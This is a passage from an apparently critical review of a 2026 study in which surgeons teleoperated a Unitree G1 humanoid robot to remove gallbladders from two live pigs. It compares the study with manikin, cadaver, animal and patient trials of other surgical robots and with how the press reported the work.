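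The bedside work also differed between the cases. The team brought in the second humanoid during case 1, which could have slowed the surgeon down, and the human assistant may not have been the same person both times. The engineers could also have changed the system between the operations, but the manuscript does not state whether they did.

The times alone also don't show that the surgeon's technique improved. The surgeon freed the second gallbladder almost nine minutes faster than the first, but bile spilled and the liver bled during the second operation. These problems could easily be unrelated to the speed.

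### What two pigs can show

The operations show that a skilled surgeon, with an expert assistant and engineers on hand, can use a G1 to dissect around the cystic duct and artery of a live pig and free the gallbladder from the liver. This was not obvious from the bench tests, in which the instrument strayed about a centimetre from the circle it was supposed to follow. The surgeon could evidently correct such errors by eye well enough to operate.

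During the operations, the team also had to keep stopping to recalibrate or reposition the robot, because the ports moved with the pig's breathing and the robot's base drifted. The training boards could not have revealed this problem. Two operations are too few to show how often it would happen with other surgeons or in other procedures.

Two operations are also too few to estimate how often surgeons would have to abandon the robot. By the usual 95% standard, two successes are compatible with a true conversion rate as high as 78%, but a very reliable robot would most likely produce the same result. *Implementation of a Robotic Surgical Program With the Dexter Robotic Surgery System* reports that surgeons completed 57 of 59 gallbladder removals with the robot. They switched to ordinary laparoscopy for the other two, once because the robot's arms collided and could not reach an inflamed gallbladder,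 and once because they discovered a liver tumour. Healthy pigs are unlikely to have an inflamed gallbladder or a liver tumour.

Liang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the humanoid allows "precise, controlled, and reproducible dissection", with a fidelity seldom seen in early robotic systems. They did not measure precision during the operations or compare the G1 with any early surgical robot. "Reproducible" is also hard to justify from two dissections, one of which took two and a half times as long as the other. They also say that redeployments did not affect the surgeon's performance once work resumed. This may be true, but they report no measurements from before and after a redeployment to support it.

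Only one surgeon worked at the console, so the results also do not show how well others would do. The five senior surgeons in the peg-transfer task took an average of 273 seconds on the G1, with a standard deviation of 87, so even experts differed considerably on a simple exercise. A stronger study would have several surgeons remove pigs' gallbladders with the G1, with a da Vinci and by hand, in random order, as the team did with its practice tasks.

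### After the operation

Liang and colleagues measured success only up to the end of the operation. They do not report whether the pigs woke up, how long they lived, or whether anyone examined their bile ducts and livers afterwards.

Other researchers have followed their animals for longer. In *First preclinical experience with the newly developed EDGE SP1000*, surgeons used a single-port robot to remove part of the bowel from six pigs. They reported stable vital signs during surgery and watched the animals for two weeks afterwards. All six were eating, drinking and moving normally within three days, and none developed complications before the researchers killed them under anaesthesia at the end of the study.

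Follow-up is particularly useful after gallbladder surgery because some injuries take days to appear. Bile can leak from a loose clip, and a duct damaged by heat can leak or narrow later. The instruments could also have bruised or torn the abdominal wall by pushing against it. Checking for this damage would have directly tested how well the software kept the instruments pivoting at the ports, but the manuscript does not describe the condition of the port sites.

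## The team's ratings, the remaining faults and the argument from cost

After the pig operations, the team surveyed people who had taken part. Four attending surgeons and surgical trainees replied, and they rated the system's overall clinical readiness at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), just below the midpoint of 3. Liang and colleagues define overall clinical readiness as whether the system is safe and efficient enough for clinical use.

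One respondent had set up the robot, two had assisted at the table and one had sat at the console. Each rated only their own job and the system as a whole.

| | People | Effectiveness or quality | Clinical readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up, port placement and docking | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Ease of inserting and attaching instruments | 1 | 3 | not asked |
| Bedside assistance | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Ergonomics of bedside assistance | 2 | 3 | not asked |
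| Console: effectiveness | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Console: intuitiveness | 1 | 4 | not asked |
| Console: fidelity of motion | 1 | 3 | not asked |
| Whole system | 4 | not asked | 2.5 |

Five of the eight rows give one person's opinion. The manuscript does not identify the respondents, but the console scores presumably come from Liu or Broderick, the two surgeons who were at the controls according to published accounts. Both are authors of the paper. The other respondents may be authors too, since all four of the paper's surgical authors took part in the experiments.

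People who have worked hard on a system are more likely to overrate it than underrate it, which makes the low score for readiness more believable than the 4s. But the four raters did not score a da Vinci on the same questions, so there is no way to tell how strict they were.

"Fidelity of motion" is how closely the instruments inside the body copied the surgeon's hand movements at the console. The team's rating of 3 for fidelity is hard to reconcile with Liu's statement to UC San Diego that operating through the humanoid is "just as precise" as operating with a surgical robot. The team rated intuitiveness 4, though participants in the practice tasks found the controls less intuitive than the da Vinci's.

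### Short reach, weak arms and heat

The respondents said dissection and instrument control were smooth as long as the surgeon stayed within the robot's tight limits. The G1's short reach and lack of strength required frequent repositioning and extra vigilance from the surgeon, even though a gallbladder removal takes place in one small part of the abdomen. Bowel surgery would be harder because it can range across most of the abdomen.

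Yip told Oitzman that reach was probably the major limitation. A surgeon using hand-held tools has to reach over the patient, and sometimes into the space of the person alongside. The ability to use these tools is one of the main arguments for the humanoid, but they also make its short arms more of a handicap.

Liang and colleagues suggest trying human-sized robots. Height alone would not be enough. In their simulation, the taller H1 did far worse than the G1, mainly because its arms had too few joints. A bigger robot would also take up more room at the table and do more harm if it fell.

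An arm has the least strength to spare when it is stretched out, because a 1 kg load held 45 cm from the shoulder strains the joint three times as much as the same load held 15 cm away. The team did not measure how hard the G1 could pull on tissue, so it is unclear how far it fell short of the strength needed.

The robot also sometimes overheated, which interrupted the work. The manuscript does not identify the part that overheated, but the arm motors are a likely cause. An electric motor holding a load still draws current unless a brake or counterweight supports it. The motor's force rises in proportion to the current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so twice the load produces about four times the heat. Surgery involves a lot of holding still, so a humanoid assistant that held tissue out of the way for half an hour might have more trouble with heat than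 the robot doing the dissection.

### Recalibration and instrument changes

The respondents saw the pauses for recalibration as a major limitation that engineers would have to fix before anyone used the system on patients. They also listed the pairing of the instruments with the ports among its strengths. Both opinions make sense if the calibration was accurate at first but became less so, as one would expect when the animal is breathing and the robot drifts. One respondent thought the system worked better in the second operation.

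Changing instruments was also slow, typically taking at least three minutes. In ordinary laparoscopy, the surgeon swaps instruments within seconds. The G1's instruments sit in a mount with a motor in the finger holes, so someone has to detach the mount and motor first. The delay is only annoying when the surgeon wants a different grasper, but it could be dangerous when an artery is bleeding and the surgeon needs a clip.

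The respondents wanted the robot to work with standard laparoscopic instruments, while the authors propose improving accuracy with open-source instruments whose exact dimensions are known. These might well be more accurate, but a hospital would have to buy them specially, which weakens the argument that a humanoid can use the instruments already in the operating room. Manufacturers could resolve this by publishing the dimensions of their existing instruments.

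### Keeping a humanoid sterile

For the pig operations, the team put gloves over the robot's arms. They acknowledge that this would not be enough for human surgery, where staff must autoclave (sterilise with hot, pressurised steam) and drape whatever touches the operative field. Commercial humanoids have no parts that can go through an autoclave. The steam, at more than 120°C, would ruin ordinary batteries and electronics.

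Hospitals cover the arms of a da Vinci with sterile drapes instead of autoclaving them, and a sterile adapter passes the motors' movements through the drape to the instrument. The G1 would need a similar barrier at the wrist, because staff cannot sterilise its arm but must sterilise the instrument attached to it. The current mount was not designed for this, and it has its own motor.

A drape could also restrict the robot's joints or cover the head camera that finds the ports. Liang and colleagues suggest transparent drapes, but glare or a fold in the plastic could distort the camera's view of the markers and make the instruments less accurate. A cover that keeps germs in would probably also trap some of the robot's heat, and Unitree lists "local air cooling" for the G1. The team's gloves may already have trapped heat, although the manuscript does not connect them with the overheating.

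### Force feedback and emergencies

The manuscript describes no force feedback, so the surgeon could not feel through the handles how hard an instrument was pressing. Surgeons have used the da Vinci Xi for years without it, judging force by how the tissue stretches on the screen. But they cannot judge the force on the abdominal wall at the port this way, because the port is out of view.

The manuscript also includes no emergency withdrawal procedure, only rules for pausing and for conversion. During a pause, the robot held its instruments still, which is sensible for a recalibration. But if the patient's heart stopped or a large vessel tore, staff would need the robot out of the way at once. They would have to open any jaws gripping tissue, pull the instruments out through the ports and move the robot back, possibly with its power off. A G1 cannot stay standing without power, so someone would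 also have to keep it from falling on the patient, though the harness would help.

The team moved one arm out of the way for the clipping in each operation, but this was a planned step. The team does not report in the manuscript how long this took or whether anyone rehearsed it as an emergency procedure.

Surgical robots already on the market also break down. Most of the reports the US Food and Drug Administration receives about them concern malfunctions such as broken components, mechanical problems and faulty images, according to its guidance page *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*. These malfunctions generally involve no injury, but the agency has also received reports of injuries and deaths. A humanoid with legs, a battery and a history of overheating would probably malfunction more often, at least at first.

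### The case for a humanoid

The team argues that hospitals have too few surgeons and nurses to treat all their patients promptly, and that surgical robots are so expensive that they are mostly found in large, wealthy centres. A cheaper robot that works in an ordinary operating room could make robotic surgery more widely available.

According to UC San Diego, specialised systems weigh about 1,800 pounds (roughly 820 kg), need a large team to set up and usually require changes to the room. The G1 weighs about 35 kg. Liang and colleagues also argue that a smaller robot would give the bedside assistant more room and everyone a better view of the patient and of each other. The survey respondents also praised the robot's compact size.

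However, the surgeon also needs a console, and in these operations the robot was in a harness. The G1 EDU that MIT bought in December 2025 came with a gantry to hang the robot from. If hospitals needed a similar frame beside the table, they would lose some of the saved space. The team did not measure the floor space its equipment took up.

The San Diego researchers suggest that a humanoid could also fetch tools and clean the operating room after surgery. In UC San Diego's 2025 article *The Robot Will See You Now*, Yip proposes that humanoids hold ultrasound probes or cameras and hand over instruments as a scrub nurse does. These jobs are tiring and keep skilled people from other patients, but no hospital could justify buying a special machine for each one. Yip also expects medical humanoids to benefit from the AI models that companies train for industrial ones. Yip thinks collecting enough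 data to train an AI on today's surgical robots would be too expensive and would raise privacy problems.

The argument from cost is reasonable, but the pig study provides little evidence for it, because neither humanoid fetched anything, cleaned anything or picked up a tool. Sharing one robot between jobs would also make sterility harder to maintain, because staff would have to clean and drape the robot between scrubbing floors and surgery.

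Julius Kernbach and colleagues propose that AI-powered humanoids begin with low-risk tasks and only gradually take on riskier ones, according to a summary of their 2026 framework on CTSNet, a website for heart and chest surgeons. The proposed jobs range from cleaning and sterilisation to direct help during operations. Yip suggests similar first jobs. Dissecting around the bile duct would come very late in such a sequence.

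### What does the robot cost?

Liu told UC San Diego that the humanoid costs "a fraction" of what a surgical robot does. This is clearly true of the robot itself, even though the standard G1, advertised at $13,500, would not have been suitable. The reseller Top3DShop's page *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot by Unitree Robotics* lists programmable EDU versions from $42,435 to $73,900. The cheapest with seven joints in each arm costs $52,367. MIT's quote for a G1 EDU with three-fingered hands was $60,000.

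A realistic price for the robot is therefore about four times the advertised one. A new da Vinci costs about $2 million, nearly 40 times as much as the $52,367 version. Even two humanoids, one to operate and one to assist, would cost about $105,000.

But the da Vinci's price covers a complete surgical system, while the G1's leaves out the console, stereo laparoscope, headset, wristed instruments and custom mounts that the San Diego team also needed. The manuscript doesn't give a total cost for the team's setup.

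Liang and colleagues concede that the low price "may partly reflect differences in regulatory, liability, and commercialization pathways". Unitree sells a general-purpose machine and has not had to prove that it is safe inside a patient, or pay for injuries if it is not. The company calls the G1 a "civilian robot", asks buyers not to modify it dangerously or use it hazardously, and gives the EDU an 18-month warranty. A company that sold a surgical version would have to pay for clinical trials, tighter control of manufacturing, training, repairs and insurance. It would have to recover that money from customers, and with few sales at first, the cost per robot could be high.

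The authors blame the limited spread of robotic surgery not only on the purchase price but also on proprietary consumables, maintenance contracts and training. A surgical humanoid would also need sterile drapes, spare parts and trained staff. Its slow set-up would add to the cost, because a hospital pays for the room and everyone in it while engineers recalibrate the robot. The humanoid could still be much cheaper, especially if factories make the basic robot in large numbers for other industries. Nobody has yet published the cost per operation, which a hospital would need to know.

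### Could it reach places without surgeons?

The San Diego researchers imagine humanoids working in rural hospitals, disaster zones, battlefields and space. The American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) also suggests that low costs could widen access, but reports that the investigators think clinical use is years away.

The main obstacle is the number of skilled people who must be present with the robot. In San Diego, they included surgeons, an expert bedside assistant and engineers. A patient would also need an anaesthetist. The team's safety plan depended on conversion, which means finishing the operation without the robot. A clinic following that plan would need someone on site who could already remove a gallbladder without it.

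The robot might still be useful there, because a local general surgeon could place the ports and stand by for emergencies while a distant specialist did an operation that the local surgeon seldom performs. This would widen access to specialists but would still require a surgeon on site. Yip's team wants to develop an autonomous surgical assistant, which could eventually reduce the number of people at the table. A clinic could do without a surgeon only if the assistant could place ports, apply clips and deal with sudden bleeding, and the pig operations tested none of these.

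### What US regulators would require

A first trial on people in the United States would face much stricter rules than the pig operations did. The FDA's *IDE Approval Process* sets out these rules. An investigational device exemption (IDE) allows researchers to test an unapproved device on patients. The FDA treats a device as "significant risk" if it could seriously harm the people in the study, and even sutures are among its examples. A humanoid that cuts and burns tissue inside the abdomen would almost certainly be classed as significant risk.

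The researchers would then need approval from both the FDA and the hospital's institutional review board, a committee that protects research participants. According to the FDA's *IDE Application*, they would have to submit a plan for the trial and a report of all earlier tests, and show reason to believe that the expected benefits and knowledge outweigh the risks. Every patient would have to give informed consent. The FDA can refuse if the earlier evidence, the monitoring or the manufacturing is inadequate, so it would examine the quality of Unitree's manufacturing as well as the San Diego software.

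The ArtiSential's existing clearance would probably not help much. Studies of a device already on the market are exempt from these rules when researchers use it as labeled, and the ArtiSential is designed for a human hand.

The most likely first step is an early feasibility study, in which researchers test a device on a few patients and may change the design as they learn. To sell the system afterwards, a company would need separate permission from the FDA and a training programme for surgeons. The FDA has cleared existing surgical robots for use by trained physicians in an operating room, so a company selling a humanoid for the battlefield would probably have to show that it works safely there too.

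## Comparable tests on manikins, cadavers, excised organs and patients

Engineers normally try a surgical robot on manikins and dead tissue before they use it on a living body. A manikin is enough to test whether a robot can hold the tools and push hard enough. Cadavers and excised organs add real tissue, live animals add breathing and bleeding, and only patients have the diseases that surgeons treat. The San Diego team tested a humanoid on live animals, but not on patients. Most of the evidence from live animals and patients comes from other kinds of robot.

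### Manikins and mock operating rooms

In March 2025, engineers from the same San Diego laboratory published *Humanoids in Hospitals*. People without clinical training teleoperated a G1 to perform seven medical procedures on manikins and other training models. Unlike the robot in the pig study, this one had mechanical hands and held the tools itself. Cameras tracked the operator's fingers, and software selected the closest stored grip for tools such as a scalpel or a syringe.

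| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Listening to the chest with a stethoscope | about 6 seconds to reach each position, but the robot's vibrations masked some of the sound |
| Feeling a baby's position through the abdomen | all four standard manoeuvres, without a clinician's sensitivity |
| Squeezing a breathing bag | correct volume in 13 of 15 breaths with one hand and 14 of 15 with both |
| Placing a breathing tube through the mouth | too little force without a person's help |
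| Cutting an opening in the windpipe | 3 of 10 cuts successful, 4 too short, 3 with unintended damage |
| Ultrasound-guided needle insertion | 14 of 20 successful (70%) |
| Passing a suture needle through a training pad | 7 of 16 successful (43.8%) |

In the needle test, one robotic hand held an ultrasound probe and the other aimed a syringe at an artificial blood vessel. Nine insertions hit the vessel directly, five needed adjustment and six missed. The engineers compare these results with success rates of 36.4% for untrained medical students and 90% for experienced anaesthetists. Those figures come from other experiments, and the anaesthetists were reaching children's leg veins, so the comparison is rough.

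Suturing went worse. The G1 succeeded about half as often as a specialised robotic system in an earlier study, which had succeeded in 86.3% of attempts. Most failures came while the operator was driving the needle in, which worked in only 8 of 16 attempts. Releasing the needle worked 15 times, and pulling it through worked every time. The needle tended to turn as it passed through the pad, where the operator could neither see nor feel it. The engineers concluded that precise needle work requires touch feedback. The pig operations did not test this again, because the console surgeon did no suturing.

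To place a breathing tube, a clinician lifts the tongue and jaw with a force of about 44 newtons, roughly the weight of 4.5 kg. Unitree lists the G1 EDU's maximum arm load as about 3 kg. A person had to help with the lifting, and the robot then placed the tube by itself. Weak arms were also a problem in the pig operations.

The manikin system's software estimated the force on the robot's hand from the torque in the arm's joints, and let the hand give way when the force rose. The manuscript on the pig study does not describe this feature. A similar method might help a surgical G1 detect when an instrument's shaft was pressing on the abdominal wall, but it would not be simple, because the force at the wrist would also depend on the stiffness of the instrument's hinges and the pull of any tissue in its jaws.

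Liang and colleagues see the earlier work as a plausible step from general hospital tasks towards surgery. A later paper on hospital tasks, *RoboAssist* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), describes a G1 with mechanical hands that fetches supplies and gives them to a surgeon in a simulated operation, without a person controlling its movements. AI models interpret speech and camera images to plan its work. The software keeps separate lists of what the surgeon appears to be doing and what the robot should do next. The robot might fetch gauze in advance, for example, but hold it back until the surgeon has finished disinfecting the skin. If the surgeon asks for something else, the software replaces only the later tasks that the change affects.

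Jia and colleagues also gave the robot three layers of safety. The robot slows down as it nears the surgeon's working area and stops at the edge. It breaks off a handover if the surgeon moves unexpectedly. A separate monitor halts the robot when a joint moves too fast or the forces look abnormal, and the robot stays halted until a person restarts it.

### A cadaver

A cadaver has real anatomy, including the narrow spaces and awkward angles that a manikin simplifies. But it does not bleed, and any harm from rough handling would go unnoticed afterwards.

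In February 2026, five months before the pig study appeared, Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues published *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*, a test of a G1 as a camera holder at Johns Hopkins University. An ear, nose and throat surgeon with more than 15 years' experience opened a cadaver's sphenoid sinus, an air-filled space deep behind the nose, while the teleoperated robot held the endoscope. The bedside assistant does similar camera work in a gallbladder removal, but in San Diego a second humanoid did this only briefly.

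The team secured the robot to a chair so that only its upper body could move, and attached the endoscope to its right arm with a rigid 3D-printed mount. A trained researcher wearing a headset steered the robot with hand controllers and talked with the surgeon throughout. The view had no noticeable drift or tremor, and the surgeon finished the procedure. The chair probably helped, since the robot's base in San Diego drifted enough to disturb the calibration.

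In an interview afterwards, the surgeon called the robot better than expected but "nowhere near the quality" of a human assistant. The operator had no force feedback, and distortions in the picture showed that the endoscope was sometimes pressing hard on the surrounding tissue, which could injure a live patient. Cho and colleagues could not tell whether the robot, the controls or the operator's inexperience was to blame.

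The robot also got in the surgeon's way by holding the endoscope in the middle of the narrow passage through the nose. A human assistant usually keeps it at the edge to leave room for the surgeon's instruments. The team thinks the problem came mostly from the robot's position and the way the mount held the endoscope. If so, a different arrangement could fix much of it.

Cho and colleagues conclude that a humanoid can meet the physical demands of assisting in surgery. That is generous, since those demands include pressing gently and staying out of the surgeon's way. They relied on one cadaver and one surgeon's opinion, and reported no measurements of force or steadiness. Developers of purpose-built robots have done larger cadaver tests. According to *Assessment of the Versius Robotic Surgical System in Minimal Access Surgery*, four surgeons attempted 17 gynaecological procedures on 11 cadavers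 with the Versius and completed 16.

The surgeon's main safety demand was an "elegant way to abort the operation", with a warning before a fault and a controlled withdrawal from the patient.

### Excised gallbladders

Another Johns Hopkins group, working with researchers at Stanford and the company Optosurgical, automated part of a gallbladder removal. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software completed this part on all eight excised pig gallbladders in the test, none of which had been used in training. The robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, which is built for surgery and has arms that mechanically hold their pivot points in place.

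The task was to clip and cut the cystic duct and artery. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides this into 17 short steps. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, puts three clips on one tube and cuts it, then does the same to the other tube. Between these steps it moves back for a new clip or a change of tool.

The software consists of two neural networks. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the full paper, the first processes the five latest endoscope images every three seconds and produces an instruction in words, either the next step or a correction such as moving the right arm to the right. The second turns the instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement.

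Both networks learned by imitating people. The researchers recorded about 18,000 demonstrations on 34 gallbladders, and began some of them with an instrument deliberately out of place so that the software would learn to recover. Recovery matters in a long procedure because small failure rates add up. If each of 17 independent steps worked 99% of the time, the robot would complete all 17 only 84% of the time. In a video on the team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once, and the software corrects it to take only one.

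Kim and colleagues describe the tests as fully autonomous, "without human intervention". No one corrected the robot's movements, but people loaded the clips and swapped the clip applier for scissors, as a nurse would. Hansen and colleagues explain that people also prepared the training organs by dissecting the tissue to reach the critical view of safety. A third robotic arm then held the organ almost upright, and an open frame took the place of the ports. The team excluded about 10% of the organs for unusual anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. The eight test organs were presumably prepared in a similar way.

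The software began with two tubes already separated and in plain view, so it did not have to tell the cystic duct from the main bile duct. Excised tissue also stays still and does not bleed, although the team ran a test with red dye in place of blood.

In a small comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than one expert surgeon but took about 41% longer. Axel Krieger, one of the senior researchers, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team ran the robot slowly so that someone could intervene. He said the next step was to test it on live pigs.

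In San Diego, the surgeon dissected through the G1 and a person at the table placed the clips, whereas at Johns Hopkins people did the dissection and the robot placed the clips. *Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Oh, Borgioli and colleagues, 2025) covers a step that Kim and colleagues left out, separating the gallbladder from the liver. The software finds the boundary between the two organs in the camera image, and one robotic arm stretches the gallbladder while the other cuts along the boundary. The team also tested the system on excised pig livers.

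These results do not show that a humanoid could remove a gallbladder on its own. The Johns Hopkins software learned the movements of da Vinci arms and would probably need new training for a robot whose instruments respond later and less accurately. It would also have to work in a living body. Even on prepared organs, eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 31% at the usual 95% confidence level.

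### Live animals

*Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2021) reports the first autonomous laparoscopic operation in live animals, in which a robot sewed two ends of bowel together in pigs. The software drew up plans, a person chose one, and the robot carried it out.

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that has more in common with the San Diego system. The experiment used two general-purpose robot arms with standard laparoscopic instruments, and software maintained the pivot at each port. A surgeon first operated by hand on four live rabbits, with small sensors clipped to the instruments to record their movements. Software trained on 849 of these recordings then operated on four other rabbits.

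In three of the four rabbits, the robot gripped the appendix, lifted it and cut it with electric current in 15 to 34 seconds. The surgeon placed the instruments beforehand, pressed a key to tell the software which stage to carry out, and could take over at any time. Software meant to recognise the stage from the video matched the surgeon's judgement only about a quarter of the time. In the fourth rabbit, the robot stopped at a limit on its arm's joints before the software could begin, and the surgeon finished by hand.

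Yee and colleagues published measurements of pivot error and a week of follow-up on the rabbits, both of which the San Diego manuscript lacks. All four rabbits survived the week with no visible abnormality. According to the robots' logs, the instruments' shafts never strayed more than 0.84 mm from the intended pivot while the software was in control, but there were errors above 5 mm while a person was controlling the robot. An expert at the controls therefore does not guarantee that the instruments are gentle on the abdominal wall, which is a reason to measure pivot error on the G1 too.

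The sensors might also be useful for humanoids, since the G1 works with hand-held instruments. Surgeons could produce training data during ordinary operations, without a robot in the room. But the G1's instruments bend at the tip, unlike the straight ones used on the rabbits, so the sensors would have to record two more movements.

Pig trials of purpose-built robots have usually involved more animals than the San Diego study. None of the trials below involved gallbladder removal, so their times are not directly comparable with the San Diego study's.

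| Robot | Animals | Operation | Mean time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hinotori | 10 pigs | partial kidney removal (20 procedures) | 47.6 min | all completed, 4 arm collisions |
| hinotori | the same 10 pigs | joining the bladder to the urethra (10) | 13.9 min | all completed |
| hinotori | the same 10 pigs | removing pelvic lymph nodes (10) | 34.8 min | all completed |
| EDGE SP1000 | 6 pigs | removing the rectum | 149.3 min | no complications in two weeks |

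The hinotori figures come from *Early experience and future prospects regarding use of newly developed surgical robot*. The five surgeons had each done more than 300 robotic operations. They completed all 40 procedures, which puts the true failure rate below about 7% with 95% confidence if the procedures are treated as independent. The same calculation for San Diego's two procedures gives an upper limit of about 78%.

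In *First preclinical experience with the newly developed EDGE SP1000*, inserting the robot's arms took an average of two minutes. The standard deviation of the total time was 13.5 minutes, or 9% of the mean. Such consistent times across six animals are much better evidence that an operation is reproducible than the San Diego team's two very different times.

Researchers let the animals wake up after surgery in some trials but not in others. In tests of the Versius, pigs were allowed to wake up after four of six oviduct removals. In *Prospective single-arm study of gastric surgery in experimental animals*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) planned to record blood loss, blood tests after surgery and the surgeon's workload in eight pigs that had stomach operations with a Kangduo robot. The San Diego team could collect the same information in its next study without changing its robot.

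### Patients

Jacques Himpens and Guy-Bernard Cadière performed the first robot-assisted gallbladder removal in a person in Belgium in 1997, using Mona, a prototype from Intuitive, according to *Robotic Surgery in Urology*. *Robotic instrumentation* dates the operation to no later than 15 April, weeks after the prototype was first tested in March. Surgeons then used the system on 200 patients, for gallbladder removals and an operation to treat acid reflux, before the FDA approved it in July 2000. The San Diego surgeons used a new kind of robot, but started with an operation that surgeons had long done with other robots.

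The transatlantic operation followed on 7 September 2001. Jacques Marescaux operated from New York to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, more than 6,000 km away, according to *Telemedicine Applications in the Era of COVID-19*. The robot was a ZEUS, made by the California company Computer Motion. *Remote Robotic Technology in Minimally Invasive Spinal Surgery* gives the operating time as 54 minutes, with no complications. *Telesurgery* gives 1 hour 54 minutes, plus 16 minutes of setup, and adds that the 68-year-old patient recovered without incident. The two operating times differ by exactly one hour, which suggests that one is a copying error.

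The delay was about the same as the G1's, but the ZEUS signals crossed an ocean. If a surgeon controlled a G1 from another continent, the long-distance delay would add to the robot's existing lag.

Trials in patients can reveal complications after the operation and problems caused by disease. *Cholecystectomy with the Hugo™ robotic-assisted surgery system* covers 20 gallbladder removals in Korea with a newer purpose-built robot. The median operating time was 55 minutes (range 35 to 123), and the surgeons never had to switch to another surgical method. Three patients had a total of seven complications within 30 days, including a major one in the first 24 hours. The researchers did not definitively attribute any of these to the robot. The equipment had three minor faults, all before the first cut.

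A purpose-built robot does not necessarily make the operation faster. *Intraoperative and postoperative outcomes of robot-assisted cholecystectomy*, a review, found that robotic surgery took significantly longer than ordinary laparoscopy in two of the four randomised trials that reported times. In one study it covers, the operation averaged 61 minutes with the robot and 44 without. A humanoid that eventually matched a da Vinci could therefore still be slower than a surgeon with hand-held instruments, and hospitals would need another reason to use it.

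A humanoid that only assisted the surgeon would also have competitors. In 1994, the FDA cleared AESOP, a robotic arm that holds the laparoscope and follows voice or pedal commands. More recently, Cadière and Himpens, the surgeons from 1997, and their colleagues tested a newer bedside robot called the Maestro. *First human surgery using a surgical assistance robotics device for laparoscopic cholecystectomies* (2023) reports ten gallbladder removals with it, all successful and without significant complications. A humanoid could in principle do more jobs than these machines, but hospitals can already use a simpler robot to hold the camera.

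Surgeons now also operate on patients over long distances with purpose-built robots. *Redefining Surgical Collaboration* mentions an operation between Orlando and Luanda, in Angola. *Pioneering telesurgery in gynecology* reports that a surgeon in Belgium removed a woman's uterus while working at a console about 20 km away. The operation took 74 minutes, with a delay of 20 ms, and the patient went home on the second day. The remote surgeon felt slightly less in control than usual, but a second surgeon was on standby beside the patient.

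## How the work was published and reported

*Nature* published the study on 8 July 2026 (DOI 10.1038/s41586-026-10796-x). The authors posted their manuscript on the preprint server arXiv the same day, and UC San Diego issued a press release. Many journalists relied on the release, which differs from the manuscript on how much a second humanoid did, how precise the robot was and who controlled it.

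### What the authors published

Two videos accompany the manuscript. One shows the control system, a session of practice tasks and an overview of both pig operations. The other shows the operations in detail, so it may include information missing from the text, such as who clipped the duct and how long the second humanoid stayed at the table.

The team put its code on Zenodo, a public archive for research files, in December 2025. The manuscript's availability statement covers only the code, not the individual results from the practice tasks. Those results would show why some junior surgeons are missing from the peg-transfer averages.

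Three of the ten authors declare outside interests. Liu is a principal investigator of the Alume Trial at the university. Broderick is a consultant to Stryker, Johnson & Johnson MedTech and DistalMotion. Yip co-founded Channel Robotics, sits on its board and runs a consulting business. None declares a tie to Unitree or LivsMed, which makes the instruments. Broderick's consulting gives no obvious reason to favour a humanoid, since Stryker and DistalMotion sell purpose-built surgical robots. The manuscript does not describe Channel Robotics' business, so its relevance to the study is unclear. The acknowledgements name no funder.

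### When did the operations take place?

Neither the manuscript nor the release gives the dates of the operations. In the only public statement about timing, Liu told Cockerill that the project took nine months from conception to surgery, but did not say when it began.

The manuscript cites some web pages that the team consulted in July 2025, others consulted on 19 December 2025, and a paper from February 2026. The team was probably drafting the manuscript by the end of 2025 and still changing it in 2026. The pig operations could have come before the first draft, or the team could have added them during revision. *Nature* normally prints the date it received a paper, which might narrow the possible dates.

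Liu contrasted the nine months with the "several decades" that, by Liu's account, the first surgical robots needed to reach live pigs. That is hard to reconcile with the history. Surgeons first tried laparoscopic gallbladder removal on animals in the early 1980s, and by 1997 they were using a robot to do it on people. The San Diego team also had a head start because it could buy the robot and the wristed instruments and use console handles designed for the da Vinci. Liu expects the technique to improve "exponentially faster" than earlier surgical robots did, but the remaining work, such as sterile parts and trials in patients, may not go as quickly as assembling a prototype.

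### Did two robots perform one of the operations?

According to UC San Diego, a humanoid and a human assistant carried out one gallbladder removal, and a "robot-robot team" carried out the other. But according to the manuscript, the second humanoid held the camera and pulled tissue aside only for "a brief interval in the first case", and a person did most of the assistant's work in both operations.

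Part of the difference may be due to wording, since the release calls the two-robot operation "a second successful surgery", which could mean another surgery rather than the later one. The difference in the amount of work is harder to explain. A late change to the paper is unlikely to be the reason, because Li (2026), in *US research team uses Unitree G1 humanoid robot to perform surgery*, summarises the text in *Nature* and gives the same account as the manuscript, including the brief interval.

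The release credits the robots with work that a person did, and a figure in the manuscript may have caused the mistake. The figure shows two humanoids at the bedside, and its caption describes one as operating the instruments and the other as handling the camera and tissue. The caption does not mention how briefly they worked together, so someone who relied on the figure could easily conclude that they had done a whole operation.

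Many outlets repeated the claim. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) attributes it to the university. The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time* and Fox News' *Humanoid robot surgeons perform first-ever remote surgery, raising AI privacy concerns* both place the two-robot operation second, but the manuscript places it first. Healthcare in Europe's *Robot-human and robot-robot setups* reprints the release and adds that the "large non-primate mammals" were pigs. ICT&health's *Two humanoid robots performed laparoscopic surgery* (2026) repeated the claim as late as 31 August.

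| Account | Who controlled the operating robot | What the second humanoid did |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscript | one senior surgeon, unnamed | briefly held the camera and tissue in case 1 |
| Li | one senior surgeon, unnamed | briefly held the camera and tissue in case 1 |
| UC San Diego | Liu in the text, Broderick in a photograph | performed one operation with the first robot |
| Cockerill | Broderick | assisted briefly |
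| Shi | two surgeons, unnamed | held the camera and tissue |
| American College of Surgeons | a remote surgeon, unnamed | worked with the first robot in one operation |
| The Next Web | surgeons, unnamed | handled instruments with the first robot in the second operation |
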